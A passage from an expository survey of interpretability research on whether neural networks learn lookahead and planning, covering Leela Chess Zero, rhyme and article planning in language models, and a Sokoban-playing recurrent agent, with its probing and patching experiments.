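The paper defines a heuristic as a comparison rule $f$, based on simple cues, that disagrees with the correct rule $g$ on at least one pair of quantities. "Pick the larger number" and "pick the larger unit" both qualify. Both rules pick 3 km over 2 cm, but given 110 cm and 1.2 m, the first picks 110 cm and the second picks 1.2 m. For quantities within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, a weighted sum of these two cues explained 76% of the variation in one model's preferences between metric lengths, while the exact margin $M$ explained 2%. The researchers also altered the parts of the activations that seemed to hold the differences in number and unit, and the answers shifted as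 predicted more reliably than when they targeted the lengths on a common scale.

The formula for $M$ shows that a bag of heuristics may differ very little from an exact method. Each bracket is a heuristic by the paper's definition, but their plain sum is the correct rule. The model went wrong because it relied on coarse versions of the two differences, such as which number is larger, without properly accounting for how much larger. Sasaki and colleagues caution that their account doesn't uniquely identify the mechanism the models use.

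Heuristics like these work on familiar inputs because training has adjusted their weights until the right answer usually wins. They fail when cues that normally agree favor different answers. In chess, this can be tested with Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on each player's back row before the game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the 270-million-weight transformer reaches 2750 Elo in standard chess but falls closer to amateur level in Chess960. The pieces still move in the same way, so a tree search could still find captures and checkmates. The drop suggests that the network depends heavily on patterns from ordinary games. But the network might still look ahead, having learned to foresee and judge only the kinds of position that ordinary games produce.

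## Do networks that answer in a single pass look ahead?

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether Leela Chess Zero's *policy network*, the part that proposes moves, looks ahead during a forward pass. They ran it without its usual tree search, so it gave every legal move a probability after one pass through 15 layers. A bot using a slightly smaller version of the network has reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess.

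Like the Chessformer network, the network Jenner and colleagues studied is a transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares. At the end, it scores a move using only the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves in the activations of those moves' squares.

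### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6 (the first move), a black pawn has to capture it (the reply), and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4 (the follow-up). Giving away the knight looks like a mistake unless you see the follow-up coming.

The team wanted positions like this one, where simple rules suggest the wrong move. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded those where a much weaker network, with 390,000 weights, gave any of the winning side's moves a probability above 10%. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the opponent's reply to be obvious enough for the weak network to find. This left 22,500 puzzles. The findings therefore concern positions where lookahead is especially useful, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

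### The square of a future move

For activation patching, the team needed a second version of each position. They made it by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving another piece. They picked changes that made Leela abandon the winning move but hardly affected the weak network's output, because a network that looks ahead should respond to such a change and shallow rules should mostly miss it. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square and one layer at a time. For a winning move with probability $p$, they measured the fall in its *log odds*,

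$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In the early layers, the square with the changed piece mattered most, because the two inputs differ only there. In the last layers, the landing square of the first move mattered most, because the network reads that move's score there. In the layers between, the landing square of the follow-up move became important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

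The next experiments traced where the information on that square goes. Each *attention head* in this network copies information between squares, with one weight for each of the $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ ordered pairs. One head in layer 12 often copies information from the square where the follow-up move lands to the square where the first move lands. In 30% of the puzzles, the weight for this pair was the largest of all 4,096. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

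Other heads seem to work out what the follow-up would lead to. The researchers found 78 heads, out of 360, whose weights match the way a knight, a bishop or a rook moves. When the follow-up was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, which should hide what it could attack from there. They used only puzzles with longer solutions, and in 60% of these the blocking lowered the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads of other pieces or a random square made little difference.

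Finally, the team trained a probe to find the follow-up. Write $h_y$ for the activations of square $y$ in some layer, $t_1$ for the landing square of the first move and $t_3$ for that of the follow-up. The probe computes

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\big(h_y^\top U^\top V\, h_{t_1} + c\big),$$

where training sets the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the number $c$, and softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. After layer 12 the probe was right in 92% of the puzzles kept aside for testing. On a copy of Leela with random weights, it reached only 15%.

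The random copy is a weak baseline. Any well-trained chess network might represent facts such as "a rook on h4 would give check", which would make the follow-up easy to guess. Jenner told Filan in *38.3*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that he would distrust any claim about mechanism if he had only the probe. Removing from the activations the direction the probe found often damaged Leela's play, but so did random changes. His case rests on the other interventions, which had large effects only where one would expect them if Leela looks ahead.

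Those interventions are good evidence of learned lookahead, but they don't show that Leela compares several lines, because each experiment followed only one. Jenner told Filan that the network might start from an attractive checkmate and find a move that prepares it, or it might consider several first moves and judge each by its follow-ups. In a few puzzles with two ways to start a checkmate, the network still estimated that it was winning when his team disabled one way, but the estimate dropped when they disabled both. This result would fit a comparison of alternatives, but the team never turned the test into a full experiment.

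The effects were also uneven. Filtering raised the share of puzzles in which the opponent captures on the first move's landing square from 47% to 83%. In the remaining puzzles, the effects were weaker, and the single weight in layer 12 mattered less than the head's other weights. In some puzzles the interventions had no effect. Jenner guesses that the lookahead always runs to some extent, but heuristics often suffice to find the move. Even if lookahead matters only for sacrifices, one such network is enough to show that a 15-layer transformer can look ahead.

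### Longer lines and second options

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applies these methods to longer puzzles and reports that Leela processes positions up to seven moves ahead. The count includes the opponent's moves, so the seventh move is the player's fourth. The evidence is weaker for later moves. Patching the landing square of the player's third move has a noticeable effect in most groups of puzzles, but almost none in some. A probe for the player's fourth move is seldom right, though it is right more often than a probe of a random network.

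Cruz grouped the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The layer-12 head matters most when the opponent captures the piece that just moved and the follow-up lands elsewhere, especially if the line ends in checkmate. Another head in the same layer is more active in lines without a checkmate. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head matters much. The first head also responds when the capture pattern comes later in the line, which Cruz takes as a sign of a general mechanism. But a large collection of heuristics could equally well include a component that specializes in sacrifices before a checkmate.

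Cruz also looked for signs that Leela considers alternatives, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves that Leela rated about equally. Patching the landing square of the follow-up in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. So Leela seems to represent both follow-ups, which is more than Jenner and colleagues had shown. The experiment is weaker evidence that Leela compares the two lines, because when two moves share nearly all the probability, anything that makes one less likely must make the other more likely, even if separate rules support each. Cruz acknowledges that the methods can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

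### Lookahead or long patterns?

One critic thinks that all the evidence from Jenner and colleagues fits a network that recognizes *multi-move patterns*, which are complicated arrangements of pieces that include the squares some pieces will have to reach later. The knight sacrifice could be one such pattern, in which a knight can reach g6, a pawn must take it, and a rook can get to h4. A network that had stored this pattern would need information about h4, so patching that square would hurt the network's performance and a probe could find the information. The critic expects unfamiliar positions to distinguish the two explanations, because a general look-ahead algorithm should work there too, whereas a network that relies on patterns has to see many versions of each one in training.

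The critic tested this on chess problems composed to be hard to guess, with positions unlike those of ordinary games. From 193,704 problems on a German association's website, the critic kept 1,895 that follow the normal rules and give White exactly one winning move. Leela's network picked that move in slightly more than half of them. It did better on deeper mates, although these are harder for people and search programs to calculate.

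The network also estimates White's chance of winning. Its estimate averaged about 40% for the mates it solved, regardless of depth, and about 30% for those it missed. A player who had seen the mate would put the chance near 100%. When White was far behind in material, the average estimate fell to about zero, even if the network chose the right move.

The 40% is the most informative of these numbers because it suggests that the network usually chose the right move without having found the mate. The result on depth is less informative. The critic attributes it to how people compose problems, since a short one needs a more surprising first move. Miłosz and colleagues found the opposite trend when a related network had to play out mates from ordinary Lichess puzzles in full.

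Jenner replied that many of the composed problems are probably too hard for Leela, which then finds the first move partly by luck because the move looks natural. His own dataset leaves out puzzles whose first move the weak network could find, so a correct first move on the remaining puzzles is better evidence that Leela detected the tactic. The critic had considered the same filter, but expected people to object that puzzles chosen because small networks fail at them would be an unfair test of larger ones.

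The critic and Jenner ended up closer to agreement than they began. The critic accepts that the results also fit a mixture of pattern recognition and some lookahead, but insists that deliberate calculation contributes little to Leela's strength. Jenner finds it plausible that lookahead makes only a small contribution, though he doesn't think the composed problems rule out a larger one. He also expects most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. They still disagree about what learning an algorithm would involve. The critic expects that a network that learned to search would lose much of its stored knowledge, and doubts that this happened in Leela. Jenner imagines a range from a lookup table to a brute-force tree search without heuristics, and puts Leela far from both ends.

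Part of this dispute is over what counts as lookahead. A pattern that accounts for where the rook can go after the pawn captures already contains a piece of a transition model. A network that combines many such pieces on a new position works out consequences when it acts, so it has some learned lookahead. It is still unclear how far networks can combine these pieces in positions unlike those in training, but the composed problems suggest not very far.

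The critic proposed retraining Leela on *helpmates*, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach a checkmate, but nobody in the exchange ran this further test. If Leela had a general method of looking ahead, it should adapt quickly to the new goal. Jenner expected it to learn faster than an untrained network, but mostly because its patterns would still be useful. None of the experiments on Leela supports retargetable search, because the network takes no goal as input and training has built the aim of winning into its weights.

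### Right answers that the last layer discards

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move Leela's network would choose after each layer. They used the *logit lens*, which feeds a layer's activations into the network's final scoring step and skips the layers in between. A player that applies the logit lens to the input, skipping every layer, has a rating of 351 Elo. The network reaches 1670 Elo without its last layer and 2268 with all its layers.

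Although play improves with depth overall, the winning move in a puzzle often ranks first after an intermediate layer but not after a later one. Sandmann and colleagues call these cases *forgotten puzzles*. They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, using filters like those of the earlier study. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and 46% end in checkmate. In 68% of them, the network plays a quiet move instead of the winning one.

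The lookahead itself seems to work in these puzzles. The probe found the follow-up in up to 79% of them, compared with 90% of the solved ones. The researchers also tested forgotten puzzles in which patching had revealed lookahead and the winning move still ranked first just before the last layer. Zeroing the single weight in layer 12 removed the move from first place in 30% of these, so lookahead had helped to rank it first in those cases.

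To find out what overrides it, they measured how much each layer favors safe play. Let $c(s)$ rate position $s$ on a concept such as the safety of one's own king, using formulas from an old version of Stockfish. If layer $\ell$ gives move $m$ the probability $\pi_\ell(m)$ and the move leads to position $s'_m$, the layer's preference for the concept is

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big(c(s'_m) - c(s)\big).$$

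For example, suppose a layer gives a probability of 0.8 to a sacrifice that lowers king safety by 50 points, and 0.2 to a defensive move that raises it by 20. Its preference for king safety is then −36. If a later layer swaps the two probabilities, the preference becomes +6. In Leela, the later layers put more weight on protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats. The researchers then shifted the activations just before the last layer so that the network gave less weight to those threats. With this change, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

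The shift did more than let answers from earlier layers through. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the shifted network also solved 34% of those for which no layer had found the answer. Across the whole set, it solved 519 puzzles that the original network had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved. A more aggressive player does better on puzzles anyway, because so many require a sacrifice. The recovery of forgotten puzzles therefore supports the idea that caution overrides lookahead, but doesn't prove it for each puzzle.

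Sandmann and colleagues did rule out one other explanation, that training had taught Leela to prefer the quiet moves in these positions. They ran the search whose results the network learns to imitate, and an average of 93% of its visits went to the winning move. The forgotten positions probably never came up in training, so the network plays the cautious moves that make sense in ordinary games.

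Leela therefore seems to combine lookahead with heuristics. The two can support different moves, and the heuristics sometimes determine which one is played. Someone who saw only the network's moves would count a missed mate as evidence against lookahead, even if the network had computed the mate before its last layer. Detecting the lookahead isn't enough to predict the move either, because the last layer can still change the output.

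### A rhyme before the line

The question takes a different form for language models, which write one *token*, a word or part of a word, per forward pass. A model that plans a sentence would have to represent a later word while producing an earlier one.

The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes one of its examples, in which the model followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had trained an auxiliary network to split the model's activations into *features*, each of which ideally stands for one concept. A "rabbit" feature influenced both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

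Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the features of the planned word and activated those of another. Jacopin (2026) reports in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that the new word appeared in the next line in 70% of 25 poems, and that the intervention worked only at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied.

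This is learned lookahead, and it partly resembles retargetable search, because a new target word produced a new line leading to it. But all the targets were words at the end of a line of verse, a narrow range of goals. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model compared possible lines. Outsiders can't repeat it on the same model, because Anthropic keeps the weights private.

### "A" or "an"

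Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in open models. To count as planning, a representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word later (*forward planning*) and to produce earlier words that prepare for it (*backward planning*). Decoding the future word with a probe is not enough, because future tokens can be predictable without being planned, as in a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

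Their simplest task is to continue a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because the word after it will be "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models of between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a", the more common article. The largest chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it, and the models in between improved gradually with size. On a similar task with "is" and "are", models below 14 billion parameters could work out the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

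The models' features for words like "accountant" were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made the model less likely to write "an", and multiplying them by five helped models that had failed. Both interventions worked even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so those models had the beginnings of the mechanism. The interventions made almost no difference for "a", presumably because a model can write the more common article without planning.

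Hanna and Ameisen tested whether this could be a simple association, in which the "accountant" feature directly raises the score of "an", by repeating the intervention with all other features held fixed. The effect became much weaker, so the feature must work partly through other features, including ones that promote the right article. Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit and simply start writing it. They reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where they also found planning features.

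Their result supports learned lookahead of about one word. Nothing in the experiment suggests that it weighs several possible sentences.

The same models did much less planning in rhyming couplets. The largest produced a rhyme about 60% of the time. Features for the rhyming sound were active at the end of the first line, and when the researchers replaced them with features for a different sound, about 40% of the new lines ended in the new rhyme, which shows forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without the replacement, then steered the model towards the new rhyme from each. It produced the rhyme about equally often, so the lines written with the replacement did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the others.

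A short rule could produce this behavior: near the end of a line, match the sound that ended the previous line. Hanna and Ameisen traced a similar mechanism, in which features for "near the end of a line" direct attention to the first line's ending, and the sound features there promote a rhyming word. This is closer to a heuristic than to lookahead. In a minority of couplets, however, the largest model had features for a particular coming word, such as "night" before it wrote "in the night", so it may plan short phrases.

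### Information that a model stores but doesn't use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They use *planning-compatible representation* for activations from which a probe can read the coming rhyme, and reserve *causally active planning site* for places where changing the activations changes the rhyme. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyme clearly better than a probe at the first word of the new line. In ordinary text, by contrast, a probe for the token eight places ahead did no better than a guess from word frequencies.

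The researchers then used pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and patched the activations at the line break from one into the other. In the Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, this changed up to 63% of the completions to the other rhyme. In every other model, including the much larger Llama, it changed almost none. Patching the activations at "fright" itself did affect the completions of most of those models. While writing the second line, these models use the activations at the rhyme word and not the copy at the line break.

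In the Gemma model, control over the rhyme passes from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30. Changing one attention head at a time had no measurable effect. Changing five heads together, so that they carried a different rhyme to the line break, redirected 57% of the completions. That is about 90% of the effect of replacing all the activations at the line break in the best layer.

The patching used only five pairs of lines, so the percentages are rough. The 95% interval for the 63% figure runs from 48% to 78%. A second experiment with more data showed the same difference between the largest models. But the study covers only the rhyme and doesn't test whether Gemma prepares the rest of the line for the word at the end, as Haiku seems to. In Hanna and Ameisen's terms, it is evidence of forward planning only, and a rule that stores the sound and uses it later could produce the same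 result.

### Early commitment in two small models

Jacopin tried to reproduce the Haiku experiment in two much smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. One prompt was a poem whose third line ended in "about" and whose last line stopped after "And found a hidden passage", just before the rhyme. Jacopin suppressed the features for the "-out" sound and activated a feature for "around", one position at a time. At every position except the last, the probability of "around" stayed near 5 in 100 million. At the last position, it rose to 46%.

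A note from July 2026 withdraws the paper's original claim that this replicated the planning site in Haiku. In Haiku the intervention worked at the line break, but in the small models it has no effect there. It works only at the last position of the prompt, where the next word is the rhyme itself. Changing the next word just before the model writes it doesn't require a plan, so the experiment isn't good evidence of lookahead. It shows that the models have features for rhymes, which a bag of heuristics could have too.

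Jacopin claims more broadly that transformers settle on an answer in early layers and that no later layer corrects it, a pattern the paper calls *prolepsis*. Llama showed the same pattern when recalling facts, so it isn't specific to planning. But it doesn't hold for all transformers, because Leela's last layer often changes the answer reached by earlier layers.

Jacopin also asks how many layers such a commitment needs. In the 16-layer Llama, possible rhyme words appeared in intermediate layers and then faded, while in the 26-layer Gemma they lasted to the end. Jacopin suggests that 16 layers are enough to find candidates but not to keep one, and calls this a hypothesis in the revised paper because it compares only two models, which also differ in training data and other details.

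### Planning one task at a time

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the Qwen models have "piecemeal planning abilities" and no single planning mechanism. A model can plan ahead to choose "an" but not to rhyme a couplet, because the article comes up far more often in training and matters more to the training score. Even their third task, which required the right Spanish article before a noun, gave less clear results than the two English tasks. The planning features in the Spanish task responded to the noun's English translation, which has no grammatical gender. Leela's lookahead seems similarly uneven, since some heads matter mainly for sacrifices or checkmates. If planning consists of separate abilities, a language model that doesn't plan its rhymes might still plan a function in a computer program.

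Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage language models to plan. The model predicts each next word of an existing text, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. If it would have written "a" before "accountant", the text supplies "an" anyway. When a model learns by reinforcement from text it has written, a bad early word can spoil everything that follows, so they expect such training to encourage planning more.

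## What does planning look like inside a recurrent network?

A network trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban has learned to plan, though it is far smaller than any modern language model. Researchers have traced how it builds a plan almost square by square.

### Sokoban and its dead ends

Sokoban takes place on a grid with walls, boxes and targets. The player moves up, down, left or right and has to get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if that square is free, but the player can't pull. A box in a corner is therefore stuck there. A box against a wall that runs from corner to corner can only slide along it, so if there is no target along that wall, the level can't be solved. A push that looks good can also make a level unsolvable, for example when it puts a box on the nearest target and blocks the way to the others.

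Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which makes it unlikely that small fixed circuits could solve levels of every size. The levels in the experiments are small, each with four boxes, four targets and an 8×8 playing area inside a border of walls. The network trains on 900,000 of them, so it can't rely on memorized layouts to solve new ones.

### The DRC agent

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network could learn to plan without planning built in. Their agent is called DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent layer whose internal state has the same layout as the board. It stores 32 numbers for each square, so the state consists of 32 grids, called *channels*. To update a square, the layer combines the values on that square and its eight neighbors using small tables of weights called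 *kernels*, which are the same everywhere on the board.

In the best-studied version, three such layers run three times per move. If $i_t$ is the encoded picture of the board at move $t$ and $s_t$ is the state of all three layers, then

$$s_t = f_\theta\big(f_\theta(f_\theta(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t\big).$$

Each application of $f_\theta$ is a *tick*, and every tick uses the same weights $\theta$. After the third tick, ordinary layers convert the state into a probability for each action.

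Training was model-free. It changed the weights in the direction

$$(g_t - v_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t),$$

where $g_t$ is the total reward that followed action $a_t$, $v_t$ is the network's own estimate of that total, and $\pi_\theta(a_t)$ is the probability it gave to the action. Actions that turned out better than expected became more likely. Nobody programmed a search or trained the network to predict the next board.

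After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. Networks with built-in planning structures did worse. One that simulated future steps with a learned model solved 84%, and one that imitated a standard planning algorithm solved 56%. The agent was trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance dropped only 3.5% on levels with seven.

Programmed search still solved more of the hardest levels. A nine-layer version of DRC solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes of computing, while a tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94% in ten hours.

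### Extra time before the first move

Guez and colleagues also made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The DRC agents then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. A simpler recurrent network, whose state wasn't laid out like the board, gained nothing, so recurrence alone doesn't explain the benefit.

In their 2024 replication, Taufeeque and colleagues also investigated the source of the 4.7% gain they found from six steps of waiting. In levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait. Waiting helped more in levels with longer solutions. But the number of positions A* had to examine in a level didn't predict how long the network needed, which suggests that the network doesn't work like A*.

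The network also takes extra time on its own. It sometimes walks in a circle back to the same square without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points for every step. Taufeeque's team recorded 13,702 of these cycles, most of which began within the first five steps of a level. Forcing the network to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the team replaced a cycle with the same number of waiting steps, the network then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. A version that could stand still for a smaller penalty did so in place of many of its cycles.

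The original agent had no action for waiting, but it learned during training to use harmless moves to wait. An agent whose state carries over between moves can spread the computation for one decision over several moves, so limiting computation per move may not prevent planning.

### Reading the plan square by square

These results don't establish lookahead, because a policy that only counts votes can also improve with time. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internal state of a DRC agent they had trained. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence.

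They expected the agent to store two facts about each square. The *agent approach direction* is the direction from which the player will next step onto the square. The *box push direction* is the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never".

A linear probe that read only the 32 numbers at one square predicted these facts far better than a probe of the raw board. Adding the eight neighboring squares barely improved this probe, though it did improve the probe of the raw board. The network therefore seems to store each piece of its plan at the corresponding square.

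Drawing the predicted directions as arrows on the board makes the plan visible. In examples from Bush's team, arrows extend forward from boxes and backward from targets, often along several routes at once. In one level, a short route appears, turns out to be blocked, and is replaced by a longer one. In another, the plan sends a box to a different target than before. Other examples come from levels where walls appear or disappear during play, which resembles closing the courier's bridge. These are selected examples, but a measurement over 1,000 levels supports them. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the decoded plans improved over the 15 additional ticks as predictions of its later behavior.

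Bush and colleagues compare this process to parallel bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at the same time. If there are three choices at every position and the solution takes ten steps, a search from one end may have to follow $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sequences, while two searches that meet in the middle need to follow only about $2 \times 3^5 = 486$.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues altered them. A probe has a vector $w_k$ for each value $k$ that it can predict. Adding this vector to the state $g_q$ at square $q$,

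$$g'_q = g_q + w_k,$$

pushes the network towards representing $k$ there.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which one box could take a short or a long route to its target. The agent normally chose the short route. The researchers added "never" to squares on the short route and a single arrow at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with vectors from random probes.

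| Layer altered | Player takes the long route | With random vectors | Box takes the long route | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors' success rates varied widely between probes, but the trained vectors did much better on average. The researchers supplied only the first arrow of the long route, and in the examples they show, the network's internal plan then included the rest. Changing a tally of votes for the next move wouldn't be expected to add the rest of the route. However, each level had only two routes, and the researchers kept suppressing one of them, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent chooses among many.

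Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) made similar changes in difficult standard levels. Altering the planned direction of a push changed the actual push as intended in 49% of cases. The network often did not follow changes that would have led to an obvious dead end. When the researchers counted a change to any of the three other directions as a success, provided it avoided such a dead end, the rate was 82.5%. If they stopped interfering after imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one.

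### Channels, kernels and competing routes

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues went on to identify the parts of the 2024 network that build the plan. Individual channels store future moves directly, so the researchers could read the plan without probes. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. Other channels do the same for the player's moves or combine several directions.

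The researchers classed 59 of the network's 96 channels as *path channels*. When they erased the information these channels carried over from earlier computation, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing it from the other 37 channels lowered the share by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the share by 41.3%.

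Some path channels represent roughly the next ten moves, and others represent moves up to about 50 steps ahead. This lets the network plan for two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions. It keeps the later push in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term one after the earlier push has happened.

Kernels extend the routes. Write $x_d(q)$ for the value at square $q$ in the channel for direction $d$, and $q+d$ for the next square in that direction. In simplified form, the forward and backward kernels make the changes

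$$x_d(q+d) \leftarrow x_d(q+d) + a\,x_d(q), \qquad x_d(q-d) \leftarrow x_d(q-d) + a\,x_d(q),$$

where $a$ is a positive weight. A box pushed right from $q$ lands on the square to the right of $q$, and the forward kernel shifts the value by exactly that step. The kernel thus contains part of a transition model. Other kernels let a route turn by passing its value to the channel for a different direction. Their weights are smaller, so a route usually continues straight ahead until something stops it.

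The network uses the same kernels on every square and at every tick, so it can learn the effect of a push once and apply it on any square, at any tick, to extend a route. NicholasKees and janus doubted that transformers would learn this kind of reuse.

Two more mechanisms keep the routes possible and consistent. The negative values that the network produces at walls and other obstacles stop a route from growing through them. The extension kernels spread these values back along the route and remove its last steps. Where routes compete on the same square, the channels for different directions suppress one another until only the strongest remains active.

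### A small level, step by step

Suppose a box stands at row 1, column 1 of an open floor, and its target is at row 3, column 3. The player has room to walk around the box. A simplified version of the network would proceed as follows, with squares written as (row, column):

1. **Marking the ends.** The network detects the box and writes "down" and "right" at (1,1). It detects the target and writes "right" at (3,2) and "down" at (2,3), because a push from either square would put the box on the target.
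2. **Extending the routes.** The forward kernels add "down" at (2,1) and "right" at (1,2). The backward kernels add "right" at (3,1) and "down" at (1,3). The pieces now form two complete routes. One goes down twice and then right twice, and the other goes right twice and then down twice.
3. **Selecting a route.** At (1,1), "down" has the value $D$ and "right" has the value $R$. Suppose each channel reinforces itself and suppresses the other by the rule
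$$D' = D + \tfrac12(D-R), \qquad R' = R + \tfrac12(R-D).$$
Their difference then doubles every time. If they start at 0.60 and 0.50, they reach 0.95 and 0.15 after three rounds. The weak value of "right" then spreads along its route, which fades.
4. **Moving.** The channels for the player's moves copy the planned push, shifted one square up, because the player has to stand above the box to push it down. Further channels pick out the player's next move. After each push, the new picture of the board erases the completed part of the plan.

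The numbers and the rule are illustrative, but Taufeeque and colleagues observed this sequence in a level with two equally good routes of the same shape. Both routes were visible by the second tick, and by the end of the second move the network had settled on "down" at the box's square. The network reinforces "down" slightly more than "right", which broke the tie. In a similar level, both routes stayed active after the researchers removed the connections between the competing channels.

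Now suppose there is a wall at (3,2). The route that starts with "down" can still grow to (3,1) and turn right, but it then meets the negative value at the wall. The backward kernels carry this value to (3,1), then to (2,1) and (1,1). Once "down" is weaker than "right" at the box, the network selects the route that starts with "right".

The real network did something similar in a larger level. Working backward from the target, it extended a route upward, which turned at one wall and ran into another. The negative value at the second wall spread back along the route until an alternative became active at an earlier junction. When the researchers forced the values at that wall to be positive, the network's plan went straight through it.

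They repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at places where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85% of cases in the long-term channels and 49% in the short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative values in those channels have other uses, such as suppressing competing routes.

### Is this search?

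The network has no programmed search procedure, so it doesn't perform explicit search, but it's harder to tell whether it has learned something equivalent. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) defined search as generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do this, partly because they couldn't find a stored value for each plan.

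The later findings weaken that conclusion. The network can hold two routes at once and selects between them by comparing activations, which don't depend on a route's length. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network a level with a route of 13 squares and one of 7, and set its internal state so that both were two squares short of the target. It chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. The network normally chooses shorter routes only because they connect to the target sooner.

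This is still learned lookahead, because the network represents future pushes, extends them according to what a push does, revises them when they fail, and uses the result to choose its present move. A value in a path channel stands for a particular future push, and the kernels combine these pushes into routes that the box can follow. Each kernel is a narrow rule, so the whole mechanism could also be called a bag of heuristics, but the voting rules in the tree example produced nothing comparable to these routes.

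The network also uses heuristics, favoring straight lines and avoiding some dead ends without fully working out their consequences. Small, seemingly irrelevant changes, such as moving the player by one square, can alter which plan it selects. The researchers have not explained how it determines when to switch from one box to another. Their account covers only one architecture and one game, though they found the same main mechanisms in four more networks that they trained from different random starting points.

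The case for retargetable search is much weaker. Because the target positions are part of the input, the network produces different plans for different arrangements, but all of these plans serve the one goal of getting boxes onto targets. The channels and kernels are also specialized for pushing boxes. None of the main experiments in these four papers gives a trained agent another kind of goal, such as bringing the player to a chosen square. The interventions imposed a different route to the usual goal, so it is unknown whether the mechanism could serve a new one without retraining.

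### Limits of the weights and limits of the architecture

The convolutional layers apply the same kernels to every square, so they can process boards larger than those used in training. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) replaced the network's final layers, which accept only one board size, with a simple readout. The network then solved some larger levels, including one that was 13×17. It also solved long zigzag corridors on boards up to 15×15, but failed on all larger boards of this type, no matter how much time it had to compute.

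The network's 15×15 limit on zigzags came from the weights that training had found, not from the architecture. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values in the path channels faded as a route grew longer. When they multiplied the weights that maintain and update these values by 1.2, the same network solved zigzags of up to 25×25. A tester who saw only the original results might have blamed the architecture for the limit.

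Recurrence doesn't seem to be necessary for this kind of planning. Both Bush and colleagues and the 2024 study report evidence of internal plans in a ResNet, a type of feedforward network. Removing recurrence did make the agent worse at Sokoban. In the 2024 study, the ResNet solved 59.4% of medium levels after two billion steps of training, compared with 76.6% for the DRC network.

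## What does a limit on depth rule out?

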